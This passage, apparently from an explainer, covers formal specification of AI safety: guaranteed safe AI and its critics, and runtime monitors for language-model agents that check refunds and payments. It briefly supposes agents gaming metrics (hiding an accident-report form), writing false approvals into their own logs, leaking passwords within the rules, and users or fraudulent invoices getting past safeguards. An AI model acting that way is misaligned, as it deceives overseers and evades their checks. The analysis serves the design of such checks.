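Companies have begun to sell this kind of translation for written policies. Amazon Web Services, for example, has offered Automated Reasoning checks since 2025. A customer uploads a policy document, and a language model turns it into variables and logical rules that the customer can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, a language model translates the answer into the same variables, and a solver checks it against the rules.

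Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" in detecting correct answers. This is the company's own best-case figure, and it doesn't show how well the formal rules match the source document. Suppose a warehouse's policy lets visitors enter an aisle only with an escort, except in an evacuation, and the translation into logic omits the exception. If a chatbot tells an unescorted visitor to leave through the nearest aisle during a fire, the solver will correctly find that this breaks the translated rules, even though the original policy allows it.

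*Safe Autoformalization* (2026) reports results on a related task, checking formalized rules for configuring cloud services. Its automatic judge, which can use background facts written in ordinary language, accepted 30 checks on 20 cases. A solver then tested the judge's decisions. It could not decide some of the checks because they depended on facts that nobody had formalized, but 96% of those it could decide held. This is a good result, but the sample is small and much of the field's vocabulary already has technical definitions.

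### Systems with no natural specification

The discussion so far has assumed that the operator has a definite intention, which a formula either matches or doesn't. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that applies formal methods for clients, argues that for most systems there is no such definite intention. He thinks there is reason to believe that, outside a few areas, nobody can write a specification that is both precise and coherent.

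The exceptions are compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and the small cores of operating systems. Their specifications are mathematically clean and easy to reason about, and small changes to the system leave them mostly intact. The boundary between the system and its surroundings is clear, and designers and users agree on what the system should do. Once such a specification exists, verification is expensive but not difficult.

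Other systems have too many specifications. Dodds lists slide decks, manuals, tests, the habits of the team and the existing program, all incomplete and inconsistent with one another. When he tells clients that their system departs from a document, they answer that it doesn't matter or that they changed it six months ago. When he asks whether the specification should allow some behaviour, they often reply that they have never thought about it.

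His main example is PDF, the document format. It has a maintained standard, and Galois worked for several years with the body responsible for that standard to formalize it. But people blame the software when a document won't open, so every PDF reader tries to repair faulty documents, each slightly differently. Most documents in a large collection were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. At the end of the project, the formal specification matched neither what PDF readers do nor what the researchers thought PDF readers should do.

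The usual reply is that the attempt pays off anyway because it brings out conflicts that prose hides. Dodds grants much of this, calling it a cliché of his field that writing the specification uncovers most of a system's bugs. A documented case is the clash that Esterle and colleagues found in German traffic law between the right of way and merging in turn. In much simplified form, let merge mean that another driver's lane is ending and it is that driver's turn, and let first mean that the driver in the continuing lane goes first:

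G(merge → first)
G(merge → ¬first)

A program that checks only whether both rules can be true together will report that they can, because both are vacuously true on a road where nobody ever merges. To expose the conflict, the program must also include F merge, which requires a merge to happen eventually. No sequence satisfies all three formulas.

Finding a conflict is useful if somebody can settle it. A legislature can add an exception to the right of way, and a warehouse operator can decide whether to change the horn rule or the aisle rule. Nobody can settle a conflict for every PDF reader and all the documents already in circulation, which explains that project's failure at least as well as the difficulty of the logic does.

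Dodds's argument is also strongest against complete specifications. He himself mentions the programming language Rust, whose compiler guarantees that a program written in its safe part makes no memory errors, but guarantees nothing about the rest of the program's behaviour. The aisle rule is similarly narrow. An operator who wants to specify everything a warehouse robot should do will soon be answering like Dodds's clients, but one who wants only the aisle rule has fewer questions to answer, starting with the one about Ana's arm.

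## Specifying AI systems that act in open-ended settings

Suppose the warehouse operator also runs an AI agent in the office, which reads e-mail, orders stock, pays suppliers and answers questions from staff. The obvious counterpart of the aisle rule is that the agent never harms anyone:

∀x,p ((Does(agent,x) ∧ Person(p)) → ¬Harms(x,p))

The formula is about as short as the aisle rule, but the designer now has to define Harms. One natural definition is that an action harms people if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Under this definition, the agent can't move a standing order to a cheaper supplier, because the old supplier's owner loses money. But if Ben writes that he has chest pains and the agent ignores the message, it hasn't harmed him, because it has done nothing. The designer can add exceptions for both cases, but an agent that can send any message to anyone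 will keep producing cases that need new exceptions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to use formal methods even for requirements this broad. They argue that testing isn't enough for highly capable systems, because testers can miss failures that an adversary later finds. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They therefore want developers to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, which takes three components:

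- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states, in terms of the world model, which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the aisle rule, the world model might describe how fast people walk and how quickly the robot brakes. The specification is the rule, and the verifier proves that the robot follows it as long as people and brakes behave as the model describes. This guarantee has the same "if A, then G" form as the following-distance guarantee, with the world model as A.

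A designer needs a world model to write requirements about outcomes. Without one, the designer can require that a chatbot never print the recipe for a poison, but cannot require that nobody gets poisoned.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| | Near the bottom | In between | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
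| Specification | The opinions of human judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The aisle rule is hand-written and covers a limited property. A broader specification also needs a broader world model, because the definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. The aisle rule requires a model of bodies, aisles and one robot, while a specification about harm could require a model of almost anything.

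The eight applications that Dalrymple and colleagues outline differ in how much their world models must cover. One is a language model that translates programs from C to Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to have none of a list of security flaws, and the world model covers only the program's permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another is an agent that designs climate interventions and verifiably stabilises the climate without damaging the ecosystem. Its world model has to describe the climate under every intervention it might propose.

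The proposal has critics, and their objections concern different components.

### A specification of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues use "never give harmful advice" as an example of a specification that is hard to write. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about some cases even when they know all the facts. The designer could instead prohibit advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking that rule requires a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes.

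Replacing harm with something measurable causes a different problem. The number of accidents that staff report may be a good guide to harm as long as nobody tries to influence it. An agent told to keep that number at zero could do so by making the report form harder to find. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues think a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further.

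In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) uses information theory to make the stronger claim that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as harm must be incomplete. A simple example suggests the same. Suppose Ben asks an agent how many painkillers he can take, and the specification refers only to his question, age and weight. He may be healthy, or he may have a liver disease that he hasn't mentioned. The specification can't distinguish the two cases, so whether it permits or prohibits the usual answer, it is wrong about one of them. The designer can add a question about liver disease, but another pair of cases will differ in something the specification still omits.

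If Young is right, no formula picks out exactly the harmful actions, but a safety rule doesn't need to. A rule that prohibits the usual answer in both of Ben's cases is a poor definition of harm, but it stops the agent from harming him by answering. Dalrymple and colleagues call such rules conservative, meaning they are sufficient but not necessary for safety. Whether a conservative rule is practical depends on how much useful work it still permits. The aisle rule makes a few deliveries late, whereas a conservative rule about medical advice would prohibit nearly all of it, including advice that saves lives.

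Young proposes enforcing safety limits physically, such as with a relay that cuts a robot's motor or by unplugging a network cable, so that they don't depend on the state of any software. These limits work best when the designer knows which physical event to prevent, which a requirement to avoid "harm" doesn't specify.

### Describing everything the agent affects

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects to the world model, arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, it would be very difficult to obtain data about the starting conditions accurate enough for a prover to derive strong guarantees.

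Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday conditions, which fails only in extreme settings such as black holes. He also pointed out that a proof about a system doesn't have to predict its exact course. His example was an oscillator, such as a mass m on a spring of stiffness k. If x is its displacement and v its speed, and there is no friction, then the energy

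E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. Since ½mv² can't be negative, ½kx² is at most E, and therefore

|x| ≤ √(2E/k)

at every moment, however far in the future. If k is 200 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 1 joule, the mass never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting position. The proof requires an upper limit on the energy but not the starting position or speed.

This is a good answer to the objection about data. The proof that the eel stays in its tank also works without exact measurements. The objection about incomplete science is harder to answer. The laws of physics may determine whether a molecule is poisonous, but that doesn't help if nobody can do the calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss world models verified against the laws of physics, and they name the immense amount of computation this requires as one of the main challenges.

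Omohundro also compared the task to building bridges, which engineers do successfully using explicit design rules and tables of material properties. A program could check an AI system's bridge design against those rules. But the rules work partly because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A system that searched for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses might find one. Omohundro accepts that today's engineering practice won't be enough against powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries, which requires someone to define that class.

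Modelling people is the hardest part for the office agent. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a description of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This works in the aisle, where the set can contain every path a person could take at, say, two metres per second, but it works badly for messages. After reading "the delivery is late", Ben could do anything from shrugging to driving off angrily and hitting somebody. No message would count as safe if the set contained every reaction he is capable of, but if the designer leaves some out, the guarantee depends on a judgement about how Ben will react.

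The proposal also allows for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001, that is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. An agent that works all day can take thousands of steps, so ε has to be very small. No proof supplies its value, so someone has to estimate it from experience, which is difficult for situations that have never occurred.

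In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, argues more generally that splitting the problem into three components only shifts the difficulty, because developers must then convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather developers spent the time asking directly which threats they are worried about and why those threats would or wouldn't happen.

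Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model makes explicit. This is fair, because a list of threats also rests on assumptions about the world, which usually nobody has written down. But the reply shows only that a world model is no worse than the alternatives, and Dalrymple and colleagues promise much more than that.

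They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an AI system could predict the world well enough for one plan to succeed without predicting all the side effects that a guarantee has to cover.

### What the verifier has to prove

Hatfield-Dodds's other main objection is that model weights are intractable to reason about. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, which he considers far too many for verification tools. By comparison, the ACAS Xu networks, on which verifiers now do well, contain only 300 max operations each. He also thinks proofs are irrelevant to the program that actually runs if they ignore rounding.

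This is a strong objection to proving in advance that a large language model is safe for every input, but the guaranteed safe AI proposal doesn't depend on such a proof. Nobody has to understand the model if the verifier checks each output before it takes effect. The model could propose a plan together with a proof that the plan meets the specification. Finding the proof may be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check one, so people only need to trust those lines and not the model that wrote the proof.

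Researchers can also try to replace the network with ordinary software. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated tool that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and produced Python code that does the same. The researchers then proved in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition also has an exact specification, unlike most of what a language model does.

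Young reports ongoing work to prove that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. If they are, the designer could still have the verifier reject any action that takes too long to check, though this would make the agent less useful.

These objections therefore seem to affect the verifier least of the three components. A better prover would make verification easier, but it would not help anyone decide what counts as harm or predict how Ben will react to a message.

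### From harm to observable actions

Designers can avoid some of the criticism by specifying a narrower action. Dalrymple and colleagues outline, for example, a system that rejects any DNA sequence that somebody could use to make a pathogen or toxin. Its world model still has to relate molecular structure to disease. Hatfield-Dodds said that a similar proposal requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

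Omohundro's simpler idea was that a DNA synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from an approved body. A program can check a signature exactly without any knowledge of biology, so the machine no longer needs a definition of harm. People still have to decide which sequences are safe enough to sign, and they can make mistakes.

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) points out that a language-model agent's "program" is scattered across prompts, tools, memories and policies, and that the agent may rewrite parts of it while it runs. The paper therefore proposes stating requirements on a log of events, such as tool calls, tool responses and user confirmations. Before each action, a monitor checks the log so far and either allows or blocks the action.

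In their main example, an agent handles a refund of 127 for order 4821:

1. The agent retrieves the order. The monitor records that the order exists and that the customer hasn't sent the item back.
2. The agent checks the return policy.
3. The agent tries to issue the refund. The rule requires the return status to be "received", but the log has "not shipped", so the monitor blocks the call.
4. The agent changes its plan and asks for confirmation that the item has been returned.

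The monitor works without access to the language model's weights or a theory of harm. The rule's value depends on who or what can change the return status to "received". It protects the shop if a scanner in the warehouse makes the change, but protects very little if the customer can do it by replying "yes, I sent it back".

Barke and Murali also want rules about what an agent believes. A grounded-belief rule allows an agent to act on a claim only if it can be derived from the agent's observable history, such as its context, memory or tool outputs. For instance, an agent that invents a plausible account number can't pay money into that account, because the number appears nowhere in its history. A related rule prohibits acting on a claim that later evidence has contradicted.

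Such rules avoid the difficulty that Dalrymple and colleagues found with "advice it believes to be harmful", because the monitor checks only whether the log supports the claim, and nobody has to extract beliefs from the network. This requirement is weaker than requiring knowledge as the operator K defines it, since under K an agent can know only what is true. If the order database wrongly lists the item as received, the agent's belief is grounded but false, and the monitor allows the refund.

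### A rule for payments

Suppose the operator wants the office agent to send a payment only after Ana has approved that amount and that payee. Treating payments and approvals as events, and writing r < e when r happens before e, the designer might begin with

∀e (Pay(e) → ∃r (Approve(r) ∧ By(r,ana) ∧ r < e ∧ Amount(r) = Amount(e) ∧ Payee(r) = Payee(e)))

At 10:00 Ana approves a payment of £400 to a shelving supplier, and at 10:05 the agent sends it. The bank's reply gets lost, so the agent retries at 10:06 and sends another £400. Both payments satisfy the formula because each comes after an approval with the right amount and payee. The formula doesn't require a separate approval for each payment.

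Barke and Murali list a remedy among their example rules: each request for confirmation produces a token, and the agent has to include that token in the action and can't use it again. In the formula, let For(e) be the approval whose token payment e carries. The rule becomes

∀e,r ((Pay(e) ∧ For(e) = r) → (Approve(r) ∧ By(r,ana) ∧ r < e ∧ Amount(r) = Amount(e) ∧ Payee(r) = Payee(e)))

∀e,e′ ((Pay(e) ∧ Pay(e′) ∧ For(e) = For(e′)) → e = e′)

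The second attempt at 10:06 now breaks the rule, since it is a different payment with the same token.

The designer must also decide which moment counts as the payment. Suppose the agent instructs the bank at 10:05, Ana withdraws her approval at 10:06, and the money leaves the account at 10:07. The agent paid with approval if the log records the instruction as the payment, but without it if the log records the transfer. Barke and Murali describe the same problem with an agent that passes a resource to a sub-agent. The same run can satisfy or break a rule depending on whether the log records the release of the resource before or after the sub-agent's work. They conclude that designers have to define how real events are translated into log entries as carefully as they define the rule.

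### When an approval no longer counts

Neither payment formula accounts for Ana changing her mind. Alglave and Cousot (2026) study this kind of failure in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*. In their example, an agent is helping a woman called Oma renew her passport. It checks her draft and records that the draft is ready, and then Oma edits a required field. The message "ready" is still in the agent's context and is still true of the old draft, but the agent shouldn't rely on it for the new one. The title refers to Magritte's painting of a pipe, since a message, like a painting, only represents something.

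One framework accepts an action only if it passes several checks. Any claim in the agent's message must be supported by accepted domain knowledge, the sources used and the messages in the agent's context, with no contrary conclusion in any of them. No later event may have invalidated the evidence for the action. The required authority must be on record, and the policy must permit the action's effect on the world.

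For Ana's payment, the condition about currency is

∀e,r ((Pay(e) ∧ For(e) = r) → ¬∃j (r < j ∧ j < e ∧ Invalidates(j,r)))

In words, nothing that invalidates the approval may happen between the approval and the payment. The designer has to list the invalidating events, such as Ana withdrawing her approval or the supplier sending a corrected invoice. This list has the same problem as the list of causes in a successor state axiom. If the designer forgets to include the supplier closing its bank account, the approval still counts as current after the account closes.

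Alglave and Cousot distinguish evidence, which has to be current, from authority, which only has to appear somewhere in the record. If the designer lists Ana's approval only as authority, a payment can pass the check after she has withdrawn her approval, unless the designer makes the required authority depend on later events. In the passport example, Oma's confirmation of her draft counts as evidence, so it lapses when she revokes it.

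An application can also lose the information these checks depend on. Alglave and Cousot describe a screen that shows "picture present" both for a picture Oma has only chosen and for one that has passed the photo check. The rule that a checked picture is usable then becomes the rule that any picture is usable. A payment system that stores both "approval requested" and "approval given" as "approval" would have the same fault. Alglave and Cousot give a method for finding which statuses an application can safely merge. It runs in polynomial time if every rule has a single premise, but if rules can have two premises, even deciding whether one merger is safe can be intractable.

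Their monitors apply the test behind the knowledge operator, allowing an action only if it is acceptable in every possible world that matches the observations. The designer supplies the set of worlds. Suppose the log shows that somebody pressed "approve" for a payment on Ana's computer. It could have been Ana or a visitor who found the computer unlocked. If the set includes both worlds, the monitor has to refuse the payment. Whoever runs the system can install a fingerprint reader to distinguish the two, or leave the visitor's world out of the set and accept the risk.

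### What a program can check

The payment rule now has several parts. A program can check much of it exactly, but each part also leaves something for people or a learned model to judge:

| Part of the rule | Exact check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The two numbers and currencies match | Whether Ana noticed an extra zero |
| Payee | The two account numbers match | Whether the account belongs to the supplier Ana had in mind |
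| Approval | Somebody pressed the button in Ana's session | Whether it was Ana, and whether she read the screen |
| Single use | No earlier payment carries the same token | Whether two invoices are for the same delivery |
| Currency | No listed event has invalidated the approval | Whether the list is complete |

The exact checks also depend on who writes the log. A language model that writes its own entries can record an approval that Ana never gave, and the monitor will accept it. The agent can't invent an approval if the approval screen and the bank's software write the log.

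An operator may prefer to let Ana approve payments by chat. When she replies "fine, sort it out", somebody or something has to decide whether she has approved paying this supplier £400. Barke and Murali call a condition like this a natural-language predicate. A designer can have a language model judge it directly or write a program that does. In their words, predicates are now "cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust". A model can make the same errors as a person detector, and a fraudulent supplier can also write an invoice specifically to mislead it. An error rate measured on ordinary messages doesn't apply to such an invoice.

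The designer can catch some wrong judgements by stating how the predicates relate to one another. Suppose a second person has to approve any unusual payment, and a language model judges which payments are unusual. The designer adds an axiom that every payment over £10,000 is unusual. If the model judges a payment of £20,000 to be normal, its answer contradicts the axiom, and the monitor can hold back the payment without a complete definition of "unusual". Barke and Murali give the examples that rotten food is never safe to eat and that a driver at a busy intersection yields before turning. They know of no general framework for recording such relations between fallible predicates and reasoning with them.

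There is little evidence about how well these methods work in practice. *Agents as Software* is an essay without measurements. Alglave and Cousot work through one finite passport example and check it with the proof assistant Lean, the solver Z3 and a test program. These checks support the definitions and the results for that example. The application still has to supply the domain knowledge, the interpretation of messages and the policy, and the framework doesn't verify them. Agent-C conformed fully in its developers' own tests, but that result also covers only the constraints that somebody wrote.

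An agent can also do damage through actions that no rule mentions. In Barke and Murali's example, a rule requires an agent to read an e-mail before replying to the sender. An agent that reads the e-mail, leaks a password and then replies obeys the rule. One remedy is to prohibit everything the designer hasn't allowed, so that an agent with permission only to read and answer e-mail can't send the password anywhere else. This stops the office agent from paying a supplier through a tool that the payment rule doesn't cover, but not from e-mailing Ben to ask him to make the payment. To prohibit that, the designer has to either allow only certain kinds of message, which again needs a judge of natural language, or predict what Ben will do when he reads the e-mail.
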